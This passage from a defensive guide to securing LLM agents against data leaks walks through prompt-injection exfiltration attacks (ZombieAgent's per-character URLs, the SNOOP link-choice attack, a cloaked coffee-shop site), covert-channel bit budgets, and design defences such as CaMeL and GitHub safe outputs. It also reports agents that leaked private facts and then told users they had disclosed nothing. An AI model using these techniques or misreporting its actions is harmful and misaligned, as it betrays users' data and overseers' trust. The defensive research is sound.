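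Codex's preset list of "common dependencies" has 71 entries, and an attacker could plainly receive stolen data at some of them. The list includes GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can open an account, and azure.com, which covers Microsoft's cloud. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) reports that Rehberger had stolen data from Codex through azure.com and that the attack still worked in May 2026. Attackers can also prepare for the preset because they know many users will choose it. PromptArmor adds that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't apply to Codex.

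The table applies the test to common kinds of entry. A destination can fail the test even if its operator is honest, because the attacker may be another customer.

| Entry | Can an outsider read what the agent sends? | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own server | Not unless it publishes data or forwards requests | Check for redirects, previews and public pages |
| Public package registry | Yes, if the agent can publish; otherwise perhaps slowly, through download counts for the attacker's packages | A company copy that holds approved packages and never contacts the public registry |
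| Code-hosting site | Yes, through public projects or the attacker's account | Download the code before the session, or have the proxy fix the account and project |
| Every address under a cloud provider's domain | Yes, if customers can run servers or store files there | Name the exact host the job needs |
| Model provider's API | Yes, if the agent can use the attacker's key | Have the proxy insert the company's key |
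| Documentation site with no accounts or forms | Only its operator and anyone who can see its logs | Download a copy, or trust the operator and recheck who owns the domain |

Even an exact host name may cover pages that strangers control, so some tools apply rules to exact addresses. Download counts carry much less data than an upload, but as with the weather requests, a few bits at a time can add up to a password. A builder may accept that risk for a session whose files have little value, but the session still has an outbound channel, and the inventory should list it.

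PromptArmor recommends leaving Codex's internet access off where possible. For work that needs it, the company advises starting with an empty list of allowed domains, adding only vetted ones, and creating a separate environment for each use. Separate environments prevent a domain allowed for one job from being used to send out another job's files.

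## Letting an agent read the web without letting it send

An allowlist short enough to be safe leaves out most of the web, so it doesn't suit an agent that researches whatever its user asks about. Such an agent has to open unvetted pages, and some may belong to attackers, who can log every address it requests from their servers. Even if the address contains nothing private, the attacker learns that the agent chose that page over others, and private data may have influenced the choice.

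In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents give facts away this way when nobody is attacking them. In one task, an agent looks up the user's role in a trade union's members list and then registers her for a community event on another site. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, but registering without one works just as well. The user has told the agent not to share her personal details with any website. Agents that had read the list still registered her through the union in 90.3 percent of sessions, which put her affiliation in the event site's log.

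Across 100 tasks and six models, agents that knew a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1 percent of sessions. In about a third of those sessions, the agent told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing. An attacker who writes the pages can learn much more by arranging the options.

Builders have three main ways to limit what an agent's page requests reveal. They can restrict the agent to addresses that the user or a search supplied, restrict it to addresses that an independent crawler has already found, or have it read stored copies of pages.

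### Addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic added a tool called web_fetch to its API in September 2025. The model may not make up the addresses it opens, a safety measure that Willison (2025) found particularly interesting. In Claude's chat product, the tool opens an address only if the user entered it or Claude's search tool returned it (Willison, 2026). If a hostile page tells the model to add the user's recent answers to the end of an attacker's address and open the result, the tool will not open it, because the user never entered that address and no search returned it.

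This address-provenance rule depends on where an address came from, not on which site it leads to. It is a deterministic control and would stop attacks like the one on Notion, in which the model wrote clients' names and revenue into an address. It doesn't hide which of the permitted addresses the model opens.

Anthropic's version also made an exception for links in pages the tool had already fetched, which let Claude move through a site with several pages. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how a site's owner could use those links to extract data. He built a website for a fictitious coffee shop that showed Claude a different page from the one human visitors saw. Claude's page gave it a pretext for spelling out its user's name and offered a link for each letter. Each link led to another page of links, so Paul could read the name from the sequence of requests in his server's log.

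He obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had from its memory of earlier conversations. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, Paul had never told Claude the city, and Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. An inventory of private data should therefore allow for what a model can infer from the files as well as what they state.

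Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. The fix makes the tool less useful, because Claude can no longer click through to the next page of a manual. The same blog post suggests a milder rule, letting the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. That would protect a user whose agent came across the coffee shop by itself, but not one who asked about the shop after a stranger sent her the link.

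Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API should also check what addresses their own tools can return. According to a version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation from before the fix, the tool could also fetch any address that appeared in the results of tools the developer runs. If one of those tools reads email, a stranger can get an address permitted by emailing it. The documentation warns that some risk remains and advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

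A harness that enforces such a rule should keep the list of permitted addresses outside the conversation and record who supplied each one. Searching the whole conversation for a matching address is easier, but then a link in a stranger's email would be permitted just like one the user typed.

### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

An agent can leak private data by opening web addresses even when it cannot modify them. After the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, got around this restriction. He sent an email containing hidden instructions and ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, found the private data that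 the instructions asked for, and opened the addresses that spelled it out. OpenAI's servers sent the requests before the user saw a reply.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they were stored in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. Babo instead got ChatGPT to remember an instruction to read his email, which contained the addresses, before answering each message. Blocking one source didn't help while the attacker could still write to another that ChatGPT accepted.

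Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly in the chat.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, explains a general rule of this kind:

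1. A crawler visits public web pages and records their addresses. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, a program looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
4. If not, the program tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and lets her decide.

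The crawler must work independently of the agents. If its records included addresses that agents had requested, an address containing a stolen password could become permitted after one agent tried to open it. Because the crawler works only from public pages, an address in its records is very unlikely to contain something the agent learned in a private conversation.

OpenAI prefers this rule to a list of trusted sites partly because a strict list would produce frequent warnings, which users might learn to click through. Checking the exact address also helps when a trusted site forwards requests, as in EchoLeak. If an attacker got the agent to write private data into the forwarding link, the crawler wouldn't have seen the resulting address, so it would fail the check.

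OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the mechanism, called Safe Url, also covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. When Safe Url asks the user to confirm, it can show the information that would be sent. This is more helpful than a warning that names only the site, but protection then depends on the user reading it.

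OpenAI describes the details in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Johann Rehberger assesses the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He had reported data theft through web addresses to OpenAI in early 2023 and later found ways around its first defences. He considers the new rule a significant improvement but points out that one of his 2023 attacks still applies, as OpenAI acknowledges in the paper.

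The attack assigns a letter or digit to each of 36 addresses that the crawler already knows. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably has that many pages in the index. Rehberger adds that an attacker could use thousands of addresses and have them stand for more than single characters. OpenAI's rule prevents the model from writing a secret into an address, but the model can still spell out the secret by choosing among public pages.

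Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers won't know about the check and will build features without it. The company's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the check. A builder can reduce this risk by sending every request, including those for images and link previews, through a single proxy that applies the check.

### Stored copies with no live request

Neither kind of rule stops an attacker who learns from the agent's ordinary choices. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, SNOOP, which never asks for private data. They put an "additional references" link on pages that agents were likely to read. The link led to their own site, which offered a choice of topics.

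In a simplified example, the user asks why influenza can be more dangerous to children than COVID-19. The site offers one link about clinical outcomes and another about biological mechanisms. The agent opens the second, and the next page offers links about immune response and pathogenesis. After a few choices, the site's owner knows roughly what the user asked, although every request was for an ordinary-looking reference page.

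The researchers tested SNOOP on four agents and three models with 500 questions from StackExchange. In 94 percent of trials, the agent made choices that they could decode. From those choices they reconstructed the concepts in the question with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of recovered concepts that were correct with the share of true concepts that were recovered, and a perfect score is 1. SNOOP needed about 6.5 rounds of choices per question. Four published defences, including one that tracks how private data flows through the agent, lowered the F1 score by no more than 0.03.

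The 94 percent figure probably overstates how often a real attacker would succeed. The researchers ran the agents to see which pages they opened early in their searches, then put the link on 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent happens to read. Still, the agents followed these links readily, while a conventional attack that told them to send a secret succeeded only 0.38 percent of the time. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions doesn't help much when a page contains only a reading list.

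The builder can avoid these leaks by having the agent read stored copies, so that choosing a page sends nothing to its owner. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode browses cached pages for this reason. A builder can set up a store as follows:

1. Choose the pages without using any private data. The store might hold the full documentation of several products, or a broad crawl of a subject.
2. Download the pages and their images before the session, then cut the agent's network access.
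3. Give the agent search and reading tools that work only on the store.
4. Return an error when a page is missing. If the tool fetched the missing page live, its owner would learn that the agent wanted it.
5. Refresh the store on a fixed schedule. If the builder refreshed only the pages that the agent had recently read, their owners could infer its choices from the new downloads.

An ordinary cache fails at step 4 because it makes a live request for any page it doesn't hold. Anthropic's web_fetch tool caches pages, but mainly for speed, and Anthropic says this behaviour may change. If another company runs the store, that company can see what the agent reads and belongs in the inventory as an observer.

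Stored pages can still contain hostile instructions, so the builder also has to close the other outbound channels, such as images in the reply window. The agent can't see today's prices or any page that nobody saved, so the design suits questions about a programming library much better than questions about this morning's news.

Liang and colleagues propose a compromise called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. The agent's program fetches a limited set of pages without using private information, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. This reduced SNOOP's score from 0.89 to 0.39 for individual questions, and from 0.80 to 0.39 for user profiles built over several turns. It required no extra work from the model. But at 0.39 the attacker still learned a good deal, so the method doesn't remove the outbound channel.

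### The most that a series of fetches can reveal

If an agent has to make live requests, the builder can work out how much its choices could reveal in the worst case, in the same way as for the weather requests. Let $N$ be the number of permitted addresses at which the attacker can see requests arrive, and suppose the agent makes $k$ fetches among them. There are $N^k$ possible sequences of fetches, so the attacker learns at most

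$$\log_2(N^k) = k\log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and $b$ bits can identify one of $2^b$ possibilities. Each page of Paul's site offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so each fetch carried up to 4.75 bits. *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that he needed about 30 fetches, which could carry about 143 bits in total.

The table shows how many fetches it takes to leak a random 240-bit key and to identify someone's employer from a list of 10,000 companies.

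| Addresses where the attacker sees requests | Bits per fetch | Fetches for the key | Fetches for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 | 14 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 47 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 25 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 13 | 1 |

Reducing the number of fetches helps more than reducing the number of addresses. Halving the number of fetches halves the maximum leak. An attacker who goes from 36 addresses to 1,000 has to publish nearly 28 times as many pages, and still needs more than half as many fetches as before to get the key. The max_uses setting in Anthropic's web_fetch tool limits the number of fetches, but the documentation lists no default limit.

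If an agent can make five fetches per request, each to one of 1,000 addresses, one request can leak up to 49.8 bits. This is far too little for the key but enough for three facts as specific as the employer. An attacker who can influence five requests gets 25 fetches, enough to leak the whole key. A single limit therefore has to cover all sessions in which the agent can read the same secret, and the count can restart only when someone replaces that secret.

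Rehberger suggests making the attack harder by answering repeated requests from a cache for a few minutes or by refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Both make it harder to spell a word with a repeated letter, but an attacker can use a code that never repeats an address. Without repeats, ten fetches among 36 addresses have $36 \times 35 \times \dots \times 27$ possible sequences, so the most they can leak falls only from 51.7 to 49.7 bits.

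The attacker would lose more information without the order of the requests, and Rehberger notes that requests can arrive out of order. If the attacker learns only which ten of the 36 addresses the agent opened, the maximum is 27.9 bits. In ZombieAgent, Babo had already solved this by preparing a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so each request showed both a character and its position. With ten sets of 36 addresses, ten fetches can again carry 51.7 bits, in any order and without opening any address twice.

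In practice, attackers often learn less than the maximum from each choice. Liang and colleagues identified the topic that matched the agent's task 93.8 percent of the time when they offered four distinct topics, but only 50 percent of the time when they offered 16. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, each choice revealed about 1.6 bits with four topics and about 1.0 bit with 16. Offering more topics therefore didn't help an attacker who relied on the agent's judgement of which page was relevant.

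ZombieAgent's addresses had no such ambiguity, because the email specified which character each one stood for. Radware reported a 100 percent success rate for an improved version. A builder should therefore plan for the maximum rather than the rate in any particular experiment.

If the agent can stop early, the attacker also learns from the number of fetches. This adds less than one bit in total to the formula's result when there are two or more addresses. With a single address, the formula gives zero, but the attacker can still learn one bit from whether the agent opens it. The formula also leaves out timing. An agent could send extra data by waiting one second before some requests and two seconds before others.

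### Covert channels and a budget for each destination

Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described the general problem of letting a program work with private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Lampson pointed out that a program whose messages are blocked can still signal through what he called covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as its effect on how busy a shared computer is. The program could run a heavy calculation to signal a 1 and stay idle to signal a 0, and another program on the machine could read the message by measuring its own speed.

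An agent can leak information through its choice of web page and through the number, order, timing and size of its requests. Liang and colleagues compared these covert channels by using each one to indicate which of four topics matched the agent's task. The choice of page was the most reliable, giving the right topic 93.8 percent of the time. Timing gave the right topic 58.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. Hiding the choice of page would therefore still leave the attacker with slower and less reliable channels.

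*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes giving each destination a budget of bits, to make leaks too slow to be useful. A program outside the model examines every message the agent sends, estimates how much hidden data it could carry, and subtracts that amount from the destination's budget, which refills at a fixed rate. Once the budget runs out, the program delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

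Metere tested the program with 15 data-hiding methods he had built himself, so the results cover only methods he thought to try. With every protection on, the hidden text messages became unreadable. In the default mode, which only logs some suspicious messages, four of the text methods still carried all their data, including one that encoded it in the choice of synonyms. Rounding the send times of messages removed only about four fifths of the timing channel, while sending them at a fixed pace closed it.

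A budget could also cover web requests, but the harness would have to count them differently. In ZombieAgent, each address looked harmless by itself, so a scanner looking for encoded text would have counted almost nothing against the budget. The harness should instead count $\log_2 N$ bits for every fetch, where $N$ is the number of pages an attacker may have prepared. It can't know that number, so it has to assume a high one. Counting 20 bits per fetch allows for about a million pages.

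At 20 bits per fetch, a research agent that opens ten pages a day could leak an entire 240-bit key by the second day. A safe budget has to leave enough of the key unknown that nobody can guess the rest. Keeping 128 bits unknown would be ample, but that leaves a budget of 112 bits, or five fetches, before someone has to replace the key. Few people would want a research agent that limited. A budget is more practical for a narrow tool such as the weather lookup with 256 cities, where each call can leak 8 bits and the agent rarely needs more than one or two calls.

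An attacker can also get around separate budgets for each destination by registering many domains and using up the budget of each one. The harness therefore needs a total budget for all the destinations an attacker might control, which for an agent that browses freely means nearly every site.

### What limits on fetches can protect

A strict limit on fetches can protect a long, random secret that the company replaces regularly, such as an access key. It is still safer to give the agent only a placeholder, because fetches cannot reveal a key that the agent never sees.

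Limits on web fetches do little to protect facts that an attacker can list in advance. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so an agent that can choose among 36 addresses for each fetch can leak it in three fetches. One fetch is enough to leak a diagnosis from a list of 30, or whether a company is about to be sold, and nobody can replace either of those facts after it leaks.

An agent that holds facts like these shouldn't make live requests to sites that an attacker could run. It can use stored copies, or the builder can use Meta's one-way switch so that the agent finishes all its browsing before it opens the private files. Even with the switch, the user's question has to be safe to reveal, since SNOOP can reconstruct much of it from the pages the agent opens.

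## Dividing the work so that no single part holds all three capabilities

An agent that finishes browsing before it opens private files never has all three capabilities at once, but many jobs don't follow that order. To answer a stranger's email, for example, an assistant may have to read the message, look something up in the user's records and send a reply. A builder can divide such a job among parts, each with its own context (the text its model works from), so that no single part has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

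Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule for these designs is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The rule also covers the model's output, which could contain instructions aimed at the next part or a link that leaks data, so the connections between parts need as much care as the parts themselves. If two parts can exchange free text, the inventory should list them as a single session, because hostile instructions and private data can pass between them.

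### Separate sessions

The accountant with the email assistant could use one session for strangers' mail and another for client files, and carry results between them herself. She could copy an invoice number across fairly safely, but not a summary of the mail, because a stranger's email may have influenced every word of it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a map-reduce pattern that automates this for a pile of documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. Another part then collects the files marked yes and sends them. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a real invoice. Text in the file can't make the sending part attach other files, as long as that part never reads the documents. An attacker can also write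 instructions in file names, so the code should refer to files by number.

A harness can also enforce the separation within one session, as with Meta's one-way switch. Ordinary authorisation software can't easily express such a rule, because it evaluates each request separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore proposes a policy engine that records what the agent has read.

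When one agent hands a task to another, Tallam's system gives the receiving agent only permissions that everyone earlier in the chain also had, so passing a task along can't add a capability. The core of the policy engine makes each decision in a few microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the whole system on a live agent benchmark.

### A read-only agent and a separate program that writes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows apply this division in a released product. The agent can read a repository but can't change it. When it wants to post a comment or open an issue, it files a request, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. GitHub calls the permitted kinds of request safe outputs. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a run goes through these steps:

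1. The agent starts in its own container with read-only permissions and a firewall. It has no key for the model provider, because a proxy outside the container adds the key to each request.
2. The agent calls a tool to request a change. The tool checks the request's format and adds it to a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. After the agent has stopped, a separate job with write permission receives the file.
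4. That job checks the number of requests, cleans the text, removes links to sites that aren't on an allowlist and checks which repository each request targets. Only then does it make the changes.

The workflow's author chooses which changes to permit and how many, such as three pull requests per run. The job that makes these changes should have only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't also open pull requests. GitHub says even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository.

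An agent without write permission can still leak private data, because a separate job with that permission publishes the agent's text. The GitLost attack didn't need an agent with write permission, because the workflow already allowed public comments. Filters can remove registered passwords and strings that look like keys, but they can't identify a paragraph of confidential plans as private.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix. No patch can make free text safe to publish, but a builder can restrict where the text goes. GitHub's October 2026 draft describes a default rule that keeps private-repository data out of public repositories and logs. Workflow authors can opt out, except in strict mode. According to the draft, "private workflows" enforce the rule, so anyone whose workflow starts in a public repository should test whether it applies there.

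Because of the delay between request and action, the agent doesn't get the result of a change during the run, as the consultancy SSW explains. If a later step needs the number of an issue the agent has just asked to create, the builder may have to put that step in another workflow.

### Eight labels and three bits

Sorting public issues requires reading strangers' text, so the builder can't use lockdown mode. Attackers are already trying to exploit such workflows. Microsoft (2026) saw prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors, including instructions in an HTML comment that the issue page hides from human readers.

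Suppose a company wants an agent to label each new public issue with the team that should handle it, and the list of teams and their components is in a private repository. A workflow can read another repository only if its owner supplies a credential for it, as GitHub notes, so the builder has decided to give this agent private data as well as untrusted content. What remains is to narrow the output. If the agent can only pick one of eight labels, a stranger who reads the label learns at most

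$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

per issue, whatever the model has read or been persuaded to do. The labels have to be fixed in advance, and ordinary code has to enforce the choice. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents the relevant settings:

- **allowed** should list the eight labels.
- **max** should be 1. The default is 3, and there are 93 ways to choose up to three labels from eight, which is about 6.5 bits.
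- **target** should stay at "triggering", so the label goes on the issue that started the run. If the agent can choose among 1,000 open issues, its choice of issue and label can carry about 13 bits.

The agent can also decline to choose, which adds a ninth outcome and raises the maximum to about 3.2 bits. The maximum returns to exactly three bits if one of the eight labels is "needs review" and a later step applies it whenever the agent chooses nothing.

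Even then, labels may not be the only output. By default, GitHub also lets the agent report that it has finished or that a tool or some data is missing. These reports contain text, and anyone who can read a public repository can read its workflow logs. The builder has to keep the agent's text out of those logs or run the workflow somewhere with private logs. When a label appears can also carry information, so it is safer to apply labels at fixed times.

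A leak of three bits per issue adds up if the attacker can repeat it. A stranger who files 80 issues can collect a 240-bit key, and five issues are enough to identify one employer out of 10,000. GitHub's limits apply to each run separately, even when runs are simultaneous, so the builder needs a separate counter for the whole repository. If 128 bits of the key must stay unknown, the agent can label 37 issues before someone has to replace the key.

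Giving the agent access only to the list of teams would protect the key completely. The limit on labels is still useful because it bounds the damage if the files the agent can read contain something more sensitive.

### A reader with no tools

The labelling job can be done without a model that sees both the issue and the private list. A model with no tools and no private data could read the issue and choose one of 20 public component names. Ordinary code would look up that component's team in the private list and apply the label. A stranger could file thousands of issues and learn only which team handles each component, which the labels are meant to show.

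This is a simple case of a design that Willison (2023) proposed for assistants in general in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them and stores the results in named variables.

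If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have VAR1 summarized. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then sends an instruction to display VAR2. It receives only the variable names, not their contents, so a hidden instruction in the email to delete the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

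Willison allows the privileged model to see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller has checked that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories, as with the component names. He called the design "pretty bad" because it makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

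The design also has a weakness that Willison didn't see at first. Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* pointed it out two years later (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and hidden text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

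An attacker who can't change the recipient may still be able to change the message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, describes a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an email with access to private notes. An instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a draft can hide such data in non-printing characters, so a person who reads the draft may not notice it.

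A builder can apply the paper test for an architecture here by imagining that the attacker's program has replaced the quarantined model. Data can leak if the program's output determines where private data goes, or if the program sees private data and its output goes to an outsider. Limiting the output to a strict format reduces both risks. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses the documentation's explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part.

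### A fixed plan and a record of where each value came from

If an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, that text can't add steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The agent commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails a named address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email.

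CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, combines a fixed plan with information-flow tracking, which records where each value came from and follows it through the program. The privileged model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the code and calls the tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that each value carries a record of its sources and a record of who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' records against a policy.

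In the request about Bob, the address carries a record that it came from the meeting notes. A deterministic policy for the email tool can require the recipient to come from a trusted source, in which case the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. Such a policy can also check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

Records have to pass from each value to anything computed from it. Nikolaou and colleagues use four levels, from most to least trusted: trusted, user, untrusted, and output of the quarantined model. If a plan computes a value $y$ from $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then

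$$\text{level}(y)=\max_i\ \text{level}(x_i),$$

where a higher level means less trust. An address that the quarantined model found in a trusted document still gets the least trusted level, because the model read it.

Tracking which values affected each call allows more than the inventory's union rule, which assumes that anything the agent reads may affect any later call. An interpreter that tracks this can let an agent read a hostile web page and then email a private file to a colleague, if nothing from the page influenced the file, the recipient or the decision to send.

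The decision to send is the hardest part to track. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that sends the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. Both numbers come from the plan, so they look harmless, but the choice between them reveals the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that the danger can come from influence as well as content.

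CaMeL handles the obvious case. If a plan sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold, the interpreter knows that the decision depends on the balance and blocks the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found three gaps that remained:

- A plan can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable then goes out.
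- CaMeL retries a plan that fails, and the retry loop runs outside the tracked program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.
- Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes CaMeL treat it as trusted.

An outsider can't easily exploit the skipped change, because the privileged model writes the plan before it sees any hostile text. But CaMeL's protection fails under some plans the model could write, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

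Willison points out a privacy benefit of the split. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be a small model on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger privileged model then sees the user's request but not her email.

### Tasks completed with and without the checks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary office jobs and tries to hijack them with injected text. They ran each task three times and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. The results below date from July 2026. CaMeL still keeps the privileged and quarantined models apart when its policy checks are off, so the rows with checks off aren't results for an undefended agent.

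| System | Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful injections in completed attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
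| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |

The checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, though this estimate is rough because the test had only 16 different tasks. A similar system called TypeGuard showed the same pattern on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It completed 15 of 21 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. Many of these tasks require a data flow that the policy forbids. For instance, an agent can't pay a bill if it may not use payment details from a file that someone else wrote.

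Separating the models stopped nearly all the attacks even without the policy checks. In about two thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about how well the checks work. The protection from separating the models also depends on the plan having a fixed purpose. When the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that could run any tool call specified in the file. With the checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then use any of the tools.

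Randori completes more tasks because its plans can make exceptions. Before the agent reads any outside data, the privileged model can mark a value as acceptable, such as the amount in a bill the user has asked it to pay. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 tasks with these exceptions and 26 without them. Both successful attacks on Randori used an exception. In each, the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. A record of sources cannot be used to distinguish an honest bill from a fraudulent one in the same place. CaMeL's designers exclude such cases from what their system tries to prevent.

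Randori also avoids leaking information through retries by testing plans on invented data until one works, and only then running that plan on the real account. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that their interpreter tracks information correctly for every program it can run. The guarantee doesn't cover data a plan has deliberately marked as acceptable, and it assumes the tools' developer labelled the data sources correctly.

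CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Suppose a plan reads messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them and sends him a note. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and returns the path that broke the rule to the privileged model, which could then write a new plan that takes the address from the user's contacts. Checking early also avoids stopping a job halfway, after it has already made some changes. Some rules depend on values that are known only during the run, so CaMeL's checks at that stage are still necessary.

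CaMeL, Randori and CaMeLoT are research systems, and a company that adopts one has to write and maintain the policies itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends combining CaMeL with a sandbox. CaMeL can check the source of each argument, which can help catch stolen data in a message that a sandbox permitting email would let through. The sandbox restricts programs that run outside CaMeL's interpreter.

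### How the parts join up again

Developers often undo a division by passing free text between its parts. If one agent summarises a support ticket and another acts on the summary, the summary can repeat the ticket's hidden instructions. Willison warned in 2023 that chaining prompts in this way is dangerous. Two of GitHub's safe outputs can also undo a division. One starts another workflow with inputs that the agent supplies, and the other assigns an issue to a coding agent. If the second agent has private data and a way to publish, a stranger's text may reach it through the first. The first agent should pass an issue number or a fixed category instead of free text, and the second shouldn't read the original text.

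Memory can carry an instruction from one session to another that runs days later. Suppose the labelling agent keeps notes on past issues, and a stranger writes an issue that gets it to save an instruction there. A week later, a maintainer's agent reads the notes while working on private code. Checking each session's inventory separately would not have revealed the danger.

GitHub's specification addresses this by storing notes separately for each of the four trust levels in its content filter. Before a run starts, a program adds notes from more trusted levels but never from less trusted ones. The maintainer's agent therefore receives nothing the labelling agent wrote after reading strangers' issues.

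That rule keeps hostile text away from trusted sessions, but it doesn't protect private data, because the labelling agent can read everything that trusted runs have saved, including any private details in their notes. A session that handles private data needs a store that no session exposed to strangers' text can read. The specification also imports older notes at the most trusted level, even though nobody recorded what had influenced them, so deleting them before upgrading is safer. GitHub can also keep an agent's memory in a comment on an issue, where anyone can read it if the issue is public.

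A later change to the tools can undo the division as well. If someone lets the labelling agent post a short explanation with each label, the three-bit limit disappears, since a 1,000-character comment can carry thousands of bits. Giving the quarantined model a web search to check facts would let it send out anything it has been given to read. GitHub's system detects tampering by comparing a workflow with a stored hash, but that check won't flag a comment tool that a maintainer adds on purpose. The company can require a security review for any change to a part's tools, credentials or memory, and the reviewer should redo the inventory for both that part and the parts it connects to.

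## What users give up, and the case for keeping all three capabilities

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows what users lose when a vendor restricts a product's outbound channel. OpenAI introduced this optional setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It uses deterministic rules to restrict requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Hostile text can still reach the model, for example in an uploaded file.

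### What Lockdown Mode turns off

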